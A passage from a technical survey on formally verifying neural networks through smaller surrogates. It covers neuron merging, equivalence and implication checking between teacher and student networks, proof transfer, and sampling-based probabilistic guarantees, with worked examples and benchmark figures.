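These figures for the 2019 method are much worse than those from its own robustness test, which allowed changes of up to 0.1. The two tests had different time limits, and Liu and colleagues required the advice to stay the same, not just to stay ahead of the runner-up. On these problems, the 2019 method's final surrogates were more than twice the size of the target. NARv shrank the networks by only 10% to 30%.

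NARv helped more on larger networks. On a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 problems within ten hours when each pixel could change by 0.05. With NARv, it solved 20. On a classifier of small color photographs with 600 hidden neurons, adding NARv increased the number of problems solved from 16 to 34 out of 48. For the smallest pixel changes on the digit classifier, though, Marabou solved all 25 problems with or without NARv, and adding NARv increased the average time from 60 seconds to 100.

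### Reusing earlier work

Each time the method repairs a surrogate, the verifier starts again on a network almost identical to the last one. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses some of the information the verifier gained in the previous round.

Suppose the verifier has shown that the merged network has no violation in which the merged inc neuron m is active, but a false alarm arises with m inactive, so the method splits m into j and k. The verifier can then skip the case in which j and k are both active. In that case m would also have been active, since its input is at least as large as theirs, and the repaired network's output is never above the merged network's. Any violation there would therefore also be a violation of the merged network with m active, which the verifier has already ruled out. This shortcut is valid only if the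 verifier has made the same case splits in both networks up to that point, all inc neurons in later layers are active, and all dec neurons there are inactive.

The gains were modest. On 1,080 ACAS Xu problems with a two-hour limit, timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new version was faster on 188 problems and slower on 119. It spent almost a tenth of its running time on bookkeeping. It also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas plain merging works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

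Another way to save repair rounds is to reduce false alarms. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) adds restrictions to the search for violations on the small network, while ensuring that an UNSAT answer still covers the original. The paper notes that in extreme cases repeated repairs take longer than verifying the original network directly.

### Convolutional networks

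Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Verifiers usually write out every connection separately, which loses this compactness. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) shrink these networks by cutting connections instead of merging neurons.

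CNN-ABS picks a layer deep in the convolutional part of the network and computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron in it. It then deletes the connections into that layer and treats its neurons as extra inputs that can take any value within their bounds. It can also remove everything that fed only into those neurons. The surrogate can still produce every output that the target can, because the true values of those neurons always lie within the bounds.

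The surrogate can also produce outputs that the target can't, because its disconnected neurons no longer depend on the image or on each other. In the paper's toy example, the terms in the target's output cancel, so the output is always 0. Disconnecting one neuron lets the output rise to 2, which is still low enough to prove that it stays below 5, but not that it stays below 1. When a false alarm occurs, CNN-ABS reconnects some of the neurons, starting with those it ranks as most important. In tests of five ranking rules, the choice made little difference.

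The evaluation of CNN-ABS used three digit classifiers with between 2,719 and 4,636 neurons, 900 robustness problems and a one-hour limit. CNN-ABS solved 1.13 times as many problems as Marabou alone, and was 15.7% faster on average on those that both solved. The improvement from over-approximation came on problems where the property holds. CNN-ABS settled most of these on a small surrogate, including 61 on which Marabou alone ran out of time. Where the property fails, CNN-ABS often had to restore the entire network before it found a genuine counterexample.

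### Proofs that a separate program can check

So far, the guarantee rests on a theorem about merging and on software that is supposed to implement it. A bug in the merging code could produce a surrogate that falls below the target on some inputs, and the verifier would not detect the error because it checks only the surrogate.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first part, which a version of Marabou can already produce, shows that the small network has the property. The second shows that the small network over-approximates the original on the given domain. Together they imply that the original has the property. A separate program checks both parts, so a third party can check the premise that links the two networks.

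The paper works this out for a different kind of merging, used in the CORA verification toolbox. It removes neurons with similar bounds and adds their possible combined effect to the next layer as an interval. For example, it removes three neurons whose values lie in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and whose outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. Their combined contribution to the next neuron is always between −5 × 0.11 = −0.55 and −5 × 0.09 = −0.45, so the interval [−0.55, −0.45] replaces them. The checker only has to confirm, layer by layer, that the remaining weights match the original and that the intervals are correct. Because this requires no search, the checker can use slow but exact arithmetic, which would also remove the rounding problem from this step.

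This design has not been implemented. The researchers expect proofs to be shorter because the networks are smaller, but they have not measured proof sizes or checking times.

Merged networks can also support other universal claims. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses them to find provable explanations, which are sets of input features that determine the network's decision as long as the other features change only within a given range. Any set of features that determines the merged network's decision also determines the original's.

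### What the guarantee costs

Building any of these surrogates requires the target's weights, so query access alone isn't enough. Each surrogate applies only to the weights it was built from, so engineers have to rebuild it after any retraining of the target, however slight. With freezing, CNN-ABS or the interval method, they also have to rebuild it whenever the domain grows.

Heavy merging makes the bounds loose, and the looseness accumulates because each layer passes its overestimates to the next. Repairs tighten the bounds but reduce the savings. In the worst case, they undo all the merging, and the verifier has to check the full network after spending time on all the smaller ones. For the merging methods, the full network is the one after splitting, which can be two or four times as large as the original.

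The networks in these experiments are small. The fully connected ones have at most 600 hidden neurons and fewer than 400,000 weights, and the convolutional ones have fewer than 5,000 neurons. The verifiers that merging was meant to speed up are also no longer among the best. In 2019, Marabou alone timed out after 20 hours on most of the ACAS Xu safety problems, whereas the best tools of 2026 settle the competition's ACAS Xu problems within two minutes each. The best current tools rely heavily on computing bounds layer by layer, and Liu and colleagues left combining their method with such verifiers to future work. These experiments therefore don't show that merging makes it possible to verify any network that the best direct tools can't already handle.

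Transformers, the architecture behind language models, pose a more basic problem because merging depends on each neuron pushing the output in a fixed direction. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and raising one raises the product only if the other is positive. A neuron can therefore raise the output on one input and lower it on another, and splitting it into copies doesn't help.

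*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) over-approximates a transformer's outputs without building a smaller network. The method computes a region that contains every output the transformer can produce on the domain, and refines the calculation when the region is too large to determine whether the property holds. The calculation must still go through every layer of the full-size model. The paper identifies the products in attention as the main new difficulty, and describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

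## Proving that a student agrees with its teacher

Merging neurons produces a surrogate that bounds the target by construction. Distillation gives no such guarantee, so anyone who wants to relate a student's outputs to its teacher's has to prove the relation after training, using both networks.

### One question about two networks

The most direct way to prove ε-equivalence is to combine the two networks into one that feeds the same input x to both and subtracts the student's outputs from the teacher's. The combined network is an ordinary network with a few extra nodes at the end, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. The verifier searches the domain for an x where some difference exceeds ε in either direction. An UNSAT answer proves that the two models are ε-equivalent on that domain. A SAT answer comes with an input on which they differ by more than ε, which engineers can use to train the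 student further.

The combined network contains all of the teacher's ReLUs and all of the student's, and in the worst case checking equivalence is as hard as any verification problem about a single network. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, so proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete. Their proof turns any single-network problem into an equivalence problem. Given a network N and some constraints on its outputs, they build a second network by adding nodes to N that encode the constraints. The two networks violate ε-equivalence exactly when some input makes N satisfy the constraints, so a fast equivalence checker would also be a fast verifier for N. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues showed that top-1 equivalence, which compares only the chosen classes, is also coNP-complete and so is no easier in the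 worst case.

### Following the difference

Verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer often do badly on a combined network, because they lose track of the fact that both halves receive the same input. A pair of networks with one hidden neuron each shows the problem. Let x lie between −10 and 10:

teacher: 3 · max(0, x)
student: 2.9 · max(0, 0.98x)

When the two networks are bounded separately, the teacher's output lies between 0 and 30 and the student's between 0 and 28.42. Subtracting the student's range from the teacher's gives a difference between −28.42 and 30. But a difference of −28.42 would require x to be 10 in the student and 0 or less in the teacher at the same time.

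*Differential verification* bounds the difference itself, neuron by neuron. Before the ReLU, the two values differ by 0.02x, which is at most 0.2 in either direction. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference is still between −0.2 and 0.2 afterward. If a and b are the teacher's and the student's values after the ReLU, the outputs differ by

3a − 2.9b = 3(a − b) + 0.1b.

The first term lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The second lies between 0 and 0.98, because b is at most 9.8. The difference is therefore between −0.6 and 1.58. The true range is 0 to 1.58, so the upper bound is exact. The computed range is about 27 times narrower than the one from separate bounds.

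In every layer, the new difference between the two networks' values is the old difference times the teacher's weights, plus the gap between the networks' weights times the student's values. The second term stays small when the weights are nearly equal.

*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this kind of analysis. It steps through both networks together, so they must have the same structure, with each neuron in one matched to a neuron in the other. It gains most at undecided neurons, whose inputs may be positive or negative. There, a single-network tool that tracks each neuron as a formula in the network's inputs must replace the formula with a plain interval, which adds error, but the difference between two matched neurons often needs no such step. *NeuroDiff* (2020) reduces the remaining error by bounding the difference at undecided neurons with sloping lines instead of *ReluDiff*'s fixed upper and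 lower limits. The sloping lines preserve some information about how the difference depends on the input.

VeryDiff, a 2024 tool by Teuber and colleagues, writes each neuron's value as a center plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1 and that both networks share. If the teacher's neuron is 5 + 5e and the student's is 4.9 + 4.9e, the difference is 0.1 + 0.1e, which lies between 0 and 0.2. Each neuron in a pair can be active, inactive or undecided, which makes nine combinations. In six of them, the difference follows from bounds the tool already has. In the other three, the tool adds an error term. If the final bound on the difference is above ε, the tool splits the domain in half and checks each half. The networks must have the same number of layers, but their widths can differ because the tool can pad the narrower layer with neurons that output 0.

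The researchers compared VeryDiff with older equivalence checkers and general verifiers on networks paired with pruned copies. Some of the copies had also been trained further. The table shows the number of problems for which each tool proved ε-equivalence. NNEquiv is the researchers' own tool from 2021, and MILPEquiv is an earlier checker that passes both networks to an optimization solver.

| Tool | ACAS Xu | Digit classifiers |
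|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | not tested |

VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu problems that both solved. In a separate comparison, it also beat *NeuroDiff* by 169 to 121 on ACAS Xu and 457 to 410 on digits. Its advantage comes mostly from differencing, since it proved about 15 times as many of the digit problems with differencing on as with it off. However, α,β-CROWN was better at finding disagreements on the digit classifiers, with 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62.

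Differencing does not help prove top-1 equivalence, and in VeryDiff it slows the proof down. Top-1 equivalence covers inputs where the reference network's two highest scores are almost tied, and there a small difference between the networks can change which score is highest. δ-top-1 equivalence excludes these near-ties, so a bound on the difference becomes useful.

The researchers tested this confidence-based version on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, using wide ranges of inputs instead of small neighborhoods. VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 problems and α,β-CROWN in 18. Some of these guarantees cover very little, because for three networks both tools could prove agreement only where the reference network was at least 99.99999% confident. The tests also used the original network as the reference, which is the weaker choice for carrying a proof from a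 pruned surrogate to its original.

### When the weights drift apart

A pruned or rounded student inherits its weights from the teacher, so the difference between their weights is small in each layer. A retrained student may compute almost the same function as the teacher with quite different weights, and then the difference is no longer small.

Teuber and colleagues measured the effect in 2021 on ACAS Xu networks. *ReluDiff* quickly proved that a network was equivalent to a copy with shortened weights, where the average weight differed by about 0.00009. In a retrained network with the same architecture, the average weight differed by about 0.48, some 5,000 times as much. *ReluDiff* was then much slower than NNEquiv even for loose bounds such as ε = 5, and it could not prove equivalence for ε = 0.05.

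NNEquiv can compare networks of different shapes because it doesn't match their neurons. It sends a whole set of inputs through the first network and splits the set wherever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. It then sends each piece through the second network, splitting it further in the same way. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so the tool can compare them point by point. Splitting at every ReLU took 54,390 seconds for nine pairs of networks. Approximating some ReLUs and splitting only where the approximation was too loose reduced this to 1,553 seconds.

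With ε = 0.05, NNEquiv took between 85 and 327 seconds to check equivalence for two retrained ACAS Xu networks and two smaller distilled students. MILPEquiv timed out after three hours on three of the four. But one of the students was not equivalent to its teacher at the tighter bound of ε = 0.005.

Networks that are too similar cause a different problem for this method. Two nearly identical ReLUs split the inputs along nearly identical lines, leaving extremely thin slices between them. The optimization software became unreliable on these slices, and in one case gave very different answers to the same problem depending on what it had solved before. The researchers added a check in exact arithmetic to confirm that a slice is empty before discarding it, and they recommend using differential tools for copies with shortened weights.

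### A one-way link

ε-equivalence is more than some transfers need. If the student classifies every input in a region correctly, it's enough to know that the teacher is right whenever the student is. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, call this relation *local implication*. The student implies the teacher on a region if the teacher chooses the correct class at every input in the region where the student does. The teacher may also be right where the student is wrong.

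Their method compares how far the correct class c leads each other class j in the two networks. It computes a lower bound, over the whole region, on

(t_c(x) − t_j(x)) − (s_c(x) − s_j(x)).

If the teacher's lead over every other class is always at least as large as the student's, the teacher is right wherever the student is. To simplify the computation, the method replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities that allow slightly more values than the ReLU does. A proof of implication is therefore still valid, but failing to find one doesn't show that implication is false. The two networks can have different architectures because the method compares only their final scores.

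Local implication, a one-way link, can succeed where the 2ε rule fails. Suppose that at some input the student's lead for "stop sign" is 0.4 and the teacher's is 3.0. The leads differ by 2.6, so at least one score must differ by 1.3 or more, and ε must be at least 1.3. The 2ε rule then requires the student's lead to be above 2.6, while local implication requires only that it be positive. Implications also chain, so if the student implies a medium-sized network on a region and that network implies the teacher there, the student implies the teacher on that region.

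Baninajjar and colleagues tried the method on neighborhoods of 100 test images of handwritten digits and 100 test color photographs. They computed the range of the difference in leads twice, once by analyzing both networks together and once by analyzing each alone and combining the results. The table shows how much narrower the range was with the joint analysis, for pixel changes of up to 0.001.

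| Small network | Digits | Color photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruned | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Distilled | 32.8% | 8.8% |

Joint analysis removes nearly all the slack when the small network takes its weights from the large one, but far less when it is a distilled student. For pixel changes of up to 0.01, the share removed falls to 7% for distilled students on color photographs.

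The direction of the implication also matters, because a proof about the small network carries over to the large one only if the small one implies the large one. On the digits, the researchers proved this direction more often than the reverse for pruned and quantized networks. For distilled students, they more often proved that the teacher implies the student, especially when they trained the student at a high temperature, which softens the confidences it learns from. Distilled students showed the same pattern on the color photographs and on heartbeat classification, but not on epileptic seizure detection.

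Some of these failures may come from the test, which requires the lead not to shrink. On the digits, the distilled students' leads exceeded their teachers' by 18 or 19 on average, with wide variation. A student whose scores are simply larger will fail the test even if it always chooses the same class as its teacher. In another of the paper's experiments, a standard verifier proved that three digit classifiers were each right throughout every tested neighborhood, so each implies the other two throughout those neighborhoods. The test is so strict that it established only between 0% and 57% of these implications, depending on the pair. The researchers explain how to check only implication, by changing the calculation to search for an input where the student is right and the teacher is not.

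### The circularity objection

A proof that the student agrees with its teacher, combined with a proof about the student, gives a proof about the teacher. But agreement is also a claim about the teacher on every input in the domain, so if the teacher is too large to verify, it is unclear why agreement should be any easier to prove. The argument isn't circular, since neither premise assumes the conclusion, but proving agreement brings back the reasoning about the whole teacher that the student was meant to avoid.

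A student that outputs 0 for every input takes no effort to verify, but proving that it is ε-equivalent to the teacher means proving that the teacher's outputs stay between −ε and ε, which is an ordinary verification problem about the teacher. At the other extreme, if the student is an exact copy of the teacher, their equivalence is immediate, but verifying the student takes as much work as verifying the teacher. A useful student has to lie somewhere between these extremes, and nothing guarantees that the total work is less there.

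Going through the student can give a better bound on the teacher only if the tool bounds the difference between their outputs directly. Suppose it instead bounds each network separately and finds that the teacher's output is at most U and the student's is at least l. The bound ε it obtains on the difference is then at least U − l. If the student's true maximum is M, going through the student shows that the teacher's output is at most M + ε, which is at least M + U − l. Since M is at least l, this is never below U, the bound the tool already had on the teacher.

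One reply to the objection is that the difference is easy to bound when the surrogate inherits the target's weights. VeryDiff's results support this, since it solves many problems that general verifiers cannot. But those results only compare ways of proving the link, not whether proving the link and verifying the surrogate together take less computation than verifying the target directly. VeryDiff also computes bounds for every layer of both networks, so using the surrogate can reduce computation only if the domain is split less often.

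Changes that make a surrogate easier to verify tend to make its agreement with the target harder to prove. A copy of the target with 16-bit weights may be just as hard to verify as the original. A distilled student with a tenth of the neurons is likely to be easier to verify, but its weights are unrelated to the teacher's, so analyzing the two networks jointly helps much less. Removing whole neurons from the target is a compromise, but each removed neuron adds its entire value to the difference between the networks.

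The other reply is that one link can serve many properties. Teuber and colleagues mention this use for equivalence proofs, in cases where running many verification tasks on a large network would be too expensive. If verifying one property takes T hours on the teacher and S hours on the student, and the link takes L hours, the detour is cheaper for k properties when

L + kS < kT, or k > L / (T − S).

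With T = 10, S = 1 and L = 45, the two routes take the same amount of work for five properties, and the detour takes less for six or more.

This reply holds only if the link covers the domains of all the properties and the student satisfies each property with enough margin. Safety rules for a controller with five inputs may well share a domain. Local robustness properties fit this assumption less well, because each image has its own neighborhood. Baninajjar and colleagues had to compute a new link for every image, which took about 7 seconds for a distilled digit classifier and 15 seconds for a pruned or quantized one. The reply also requires L to be finite in practice. If the teacher is so large that no tool can verify even one property of it directly, reusing the link for a thousand properties doesn't help unless the link is much easier to prove.

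### Reusing the proof instead of the result

Engineers can reuse parts of one network's proof by checking them again on a second network, instead of transferring the verified result itself. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this for a network and its quantized or pruned versions.

The tool FANC stores *templates*. A template is a set of values for the neurons at a middle layer, such as a range for each neuron, from which the remaining layers always produce the right answer. To verify a new input region, FANC computes bounds only up to that layer. If the bounds fit inside the template, the proof is complete without analyzing the remaining layers.

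In an example from the paper, one input lies between 0 and 0.1 and another between 0.3 and 0.4. A neuron multiplies each by 5 and adds the results, giving a value between 1.5 and 2.5. Changing the first weight to 4 gives a range from 1.5 to 2.4, so a template that allows values from 1 to 3 covers both versions. The later layers have changed too, so FANC first adjusts the template until it is valid for the new network. The resulting proof is based on the new network's own weights, so it doesn't need a separate proof linking that network to the original. A template that doesn't fit adds time but can't lead to a false proof.

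On robustly trained image classifiers, FANC verified quantized versions up to 4.1 times as fast as the same verifier without templates, with a median of 1.55 times. For pruned versions, the maximum was 2.8 and the median 1.48. FANC proves exactly the same properties as the verifier it builds on. Ugare and colleagues note that templates don't transfer between two arbitrary networks, because the method relies on each layer's outputs being close in both.

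Four years later, all three of them took part in a more sober assessment. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates within a single network, where one proof about an image is supposed to speed up thousands of others about the same image. In their cost model, a network has L layers of equal cost, the template sits after layer k, and a share ρ of the problems fit inside it. Then

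speedup = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ · (L − k)/L),

where the overhead is the cost of building and checking templates, as a share of the normal running time. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 3 and 60% of problems fitting, the speedup is at most about 1.5, even with no overhead. Later layers usually give more matches, but they also leave less work to skip.

The number of matches depends on undecided neurons. A neuron that is undecided in any problem a template covers must also be undecided in the template. When different problems leave different neurons undecided, a template that covers them all is too loose for the verifier to prove anything from it. Das and colleagues therefore measure what share of neurons stay decided across most of the problems. If that share is low, templates are unlikely to help.

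The experiments covered 48 combinations of network, verifier and method of generating problems, with 750,000 problems per network. The established approach, which always puts one template at each of two fixed layers, made verification up to 1.91 times as fast. Where few or no problems matched a template, it made verification 1% to 14% slower. Networks trained for provable robustness mostly benefited, while an ordinarily trained network had no matches on color photographs. The researchers' tool, FastCert, first samples 200 problems per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed approach on average, and it reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6% in cases where templates could not help.

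These figures are for one network with fixed weights, so they don't directly measure transfer between two networks. But the same restriction on undecided neurons applies to any template that has to cover both a surrogate and its target, and FANC has so far relied on the two having matching layers. A distilled student with its own architecture has no layer that corresponds to the teacher's layer k, so a template from the student can't be reused in the teacher.

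## Agreement on samples and probabilistic guarantees

When a teacher is too large for any equivalence checker, nobody can prove that a distilled student agrees with it, but running both models on the same randomly drawn inputs and counting the disagreements gives an estimate of how often they agree. Classifiers disagree on an input when they choose different classes, and models with numerical outputs disagree when those outputs differ by more than a chosen ε.

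### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the models disagree on a share p of inputs. A single random input misses the disagreements with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p is greater than ln(1/β)/n, this probability is below β. So after n inputs without a disagreement, one can conclude with confidence 1 − β that

p ≤ ln(1/β)/n.

Learning theorists call guarantees of this form *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. These guarantees allow for an unrepresentative sample, which occurs with probability at most β. Even when the sample is representative, they allow a small share of inputs to be exceptions.

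For 99% confidence, β is 0.01, so showing that the models disagree on at most one input in 10,000 takes ln(1/0.01)/0.0001, or about 46,052 inputs. If the models agree on all of them, and a verifier has proved that the student never outputs a forbidden class, then with 99% confidence the teacher outputs a forbidden class on at most one input in 10,000.

The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the size of either model, so the method works for a teacher of any size. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the sample, but detecting a disagreement rate ten times lower takes ten times as many inputs. The earlier target with a steep ramp differed from its surrogate on 2.5% of the domain, and 185 random inputs are enough to bring the chance of missing that disagreement below 1%.

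At a disagreement rate of 0.0001, a billion uses could still contain 100,000 disagreements. To show that a billion uses would contain at most one on average, engineers would need about 4.6 billion samples without a disagreement, which is more than the number of uses the test was meant to cover.

A student will often disagree with its teacher somewhere in a sample of 46,052 inputs. One disagreement raises the 99% bound from 4.605/n to about 6.64/n, which is 0.000144 for this sample. Engineers can't restore the original bound by retraining the student on that input and confirming that it now agrees on all 46,052. They also can't test ten students on the same sample and report only the one that passed, unless they divide β by ten, which raises the required sample to 69,078.

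### Which inputs the bound covers

The bound assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the target will receive in use. If the test distribution differs from the one in use, the guarantee weakens by up to their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. A distance of 0.01 turns a bound of 0.0001 into 0.0101, about a hundred times higher. For images or text, engineers usually have no way to measure this distance.

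The test inputs must also be new to the student, since training has already pushed it toward the teacher on the training inputs.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that nobody deliberately chooses inputs on which the models disagree, as an attacker would. A flaw planted behind a rare trigger may have almost no chance of appearing in a random sample.

An optimizer can have a similar effect without any malice. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study surrogates that predict the results of expensive experiments, such as how well a new material captures carbon dioxide. Suppose a surrogate overrates a share p of random candidates, and a search picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. The search favors overrated candidates, so the chance that it picks one can be as high as

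1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a surrogate overrates each independently drawn candidate with probability p = 0.0001, the chance that its top choice among N = 10,000 is overrated can be as high as 63%, or far lower, depending on where the errors lie. In one experiment, two surrogates of the same type overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each picked the best of 1,000, the first never picked an overrated candidate and the second always did.

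Their solution is to sample the selection process itself. The auditor repeatedly draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate pick one, and checks that pick with a real experiment. By the same formula as before, about 300 rounds without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of picks are bad. This works for an optimizer that the auditor can run in advance, but not for an attacker whose method is unknown.

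### Between the samples

Two models that agree at a sampled point may still disagree at nearby inputs, and robustness depends on those inputs. Drawing more random points from the neighborhood isn't enough, because robustness must hold at every input in it, and sampling only bounds the share of the neighborhood where the models disagree.

The gap can be very large in practice. In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) distilled a teacher trained to resist attacks into a smaller image classifier. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly before and after an attack that searched for a harmful change of limited size. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

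| Model | Unaltered | Changes up to 0.003 | Changes up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 63.1 | 59.4 | 49.0 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 66.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Student, KDIGA | 54.2 | 37.5 | 9.2 |

The ordinary student was more accurate than its teacher on unaltered images but had almost none of the teacher's robustness. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) study this mismatch directly in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, asking whether teacher and student disagree near correctly classified examples.

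The method in the last row is KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment). The input gradient measures how quickly the training loss changes with small changes to each pixel. KDIGA adds a penalty to ordinary distillation for any difference between the student's and the teacher's input gradients, which also trains the student to respond to small input changes as the teacher does.

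Shao and colleagues also give a theorem that if the teacher is robust to changes of a certain size around the training data, then so is the student. The theorem assumes that the student's training loss is exactly zero and that both networks are linear throughout the neighborhoods in question. A linear function is determined by its value and gradients at one point, so if these match, the two networks are identical in the whole neighborhood.

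Both assumptions are idealizations. The loss includes a term that is zero only if the student is 100% confident in the correct class, which softmax never gives for finite scores. The proof also assumes that matching the gradient of the loss forces the gradient of every class score to match, which isn't true when there are three or more classes. Let u be the size of some change to an image whose correct class is the first of three:

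student's scores: 2, 0, 0
teacher's scores: 2, 10u, −10u

Both networks are linear, and their scores are identical at u = 0. Their loss gradients are also identical there, because the teacher's second score rises as fast as its third falls, so the effects on the loss cancel. But at u = 0.3, the teacher's second score is 3 and the teacher changes its answer, while the student never does. Swapping the two networks gives a robust teacher and a non-robust student. Matching the gradients of all the scores would rule out both cases.

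With that repair, the two networks would be identical in the neighborhood, and robustness would transfer in either direction. This doesn't help verify the teacher, though, because if the teacher is known to be linear around an image, its own scores and gradients at that image are enough to determine whether it is robust there. Each pixel can shrink the top class's lead by at most the size of the change times that pixel's gradient, and adding up these amounts over all pixels gives the worst case.

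Shao and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference between the two models' losses without assuming linearity. The bound includes a term for how far each network can depart from linearity within the neighborhood. Calculating that term for the teacher again requires knowing how a large network behaves on every input in a region.

Their experiments also show why a student's robustness is weak evidence about its teacher. When they used KDIGA to distill an ordinarily trained vision transformer into a smaller network, the student classified 25% of images correctly under a strong attack with changes of up to 0.003, compared with 6% for the teacher.

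More recent work also uses a teacher to train a student. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma, 2026) use distillation to train networks whose robustness a verifier can certify, and the certificates apply to these student networks.

### From a verified student to its teacher

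*Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to use a proof about the small model to get a guarantee on the large one. They distill a large teacher into a small student with aligned gradients, and assume that a verifier can prove the student globally robust. They then derive a *sample complexity* for the distillation, a number of samples large enough for the student's proof to give a PAC guarantee on the teacher's global robustness.

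A sample complexity for training is usually much larger than the sample needed for a test, because it has to cover every student that training might have produced. In the standard bound for H possible students, one that agrees with its teacher on all n training inputs disagrees elsewhere at a rate of at most

(ln H + ln(1/β))/n.

A student with 500 parameters of 8 bits each can take H = 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ different forms, so ln H is about 2,773. Showing with 99% confidence that its disagreement rate is at most 0.0001 then takes about 28 million training inputs, compared with 46,052 new inputs if the finished student is tested instead. Either result covers only agreement at individual inputs, not robustness.

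It is also demanding to assume that a verifier can handle the student. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods for verifying global robustness, including the 2024 one, as limited to networks with hundreds of parameters. A single neuron connected to every pixel of a standard 28-by-28 image of a digit needs 784 weights. A student small enough to verify would therefore have great difficulty imitating even a modest image classifier.

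### Testing the target directly

Measuring agreement means running the target on every sample, so a tester could use the same samples to test the target directly. If the property is that the target never chooses a forbidden class, the tester can check its answers. After 46,052 inputs without a violation, the violation rate is at most 0.0001 with 99% confidence. This is the same bound as the one obtained through the student, but it doesn't require training or verifying a student. *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* uses this approach in a tool called PROVERO, which tests a network until it can prove that a probabilistic property holds.

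Testing the teacher directly can also give a much tighter bound on its violation rate. Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher on 5% of inputs, but the teacher never violates the property. Verifying the student can't show that the teacher's violation rate is below 5%, because every disagreement has to be counted as a possible violation. Direct testing counts only the teacher's actual violations, so this limit doesn't apply.

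As with a proven link, the student has an advantage when there are many properties to check, because one bound on disagreement covers them all, including any that engineers think of after seeing the sample. To test 1,000 properties directly with the same overall confidence, engineers would have to divide β by 1,000, which raises the bound for each property from 0.0001 to 0.00025. Accepting the looser bound is much easier than building and verifying a student, and if they store the target's outputs, they don't have to run the target again. But direct testing requires them to fix the list of properties before looking at the results.

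Robustness is harder to test directly because a single output can't show whether it holds. Blohm and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the 2024 method, still dropped the student and tested the target, even though a student might seem most useful here.

The method draws random inputs and runs a *local robustness oracle* on each. This is any tool that estimates how far the input must change before the target's answer changes. The method records this distance together with the target's confidence in its answer. If the smallest distance among samples with at least 90% confidence is 0.02, then only a small share of the target's answers with that much confidence, below η/p_min, should be vulnerable to changes smaller than 0.02. Here η is the rate of exceptions among all inputs, and p_min is a lower bound on how often the target is that confident.

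With η = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the share is 1% and the method needs 989,534 samples. This is about 21 times the 46,052 from the simple bound because the guarantee covers all combinations of distance and confidence at once. The sample count doesn't depend on image size, the number of classes or the network, since the method uses only two numbers per sample.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the oracle. An attack can find a harmful change but miss a smaller one, so its distances may be too large. The guarantee then covers only what that attack would find. A verifier returns a distance within which it has proved the answer can't change. The table shows the largest network tested with each kind of oracle.

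| Oracle | Parameters | Samples | Exceptions allowed among confident answers | Longest average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (PGD) | 9.5 million | 989,534 | 1% | 5.1 hours |
| Verifier (auto_LiRPA) | 1.7 million | 31,635 | 5% | 4.1 hours |

The verifier took about half a second per sample. Baninajjar and colleagues needed about 7 seconds per image just to compute the link between a distilled digit classifier and its teacher. The networks and computers were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect that verifying a student would save time.

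Blohm and colleagues compared their guarantees with results on separate test images in 230 runs, and the two were consistent in 211. They attribute most of the 19 failures to certain data splits that may have been unrepresentative. Without those splits, 5 of 180 runs failed, a rate of 2.8%, somewhat above the intended 1%.

Their samples were also not really new images. They made them by adding random noise to images held back from training, so for color photographs, nearly a million samples came from about 10,000 originals. They prove that if the sampled distribution is at a total variation distance of Λ from the true one, the share of exceptions is below

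(η + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

For the settings above, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. At Λ = 0.005 the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

### Surrogates that reduce the cost of measurement

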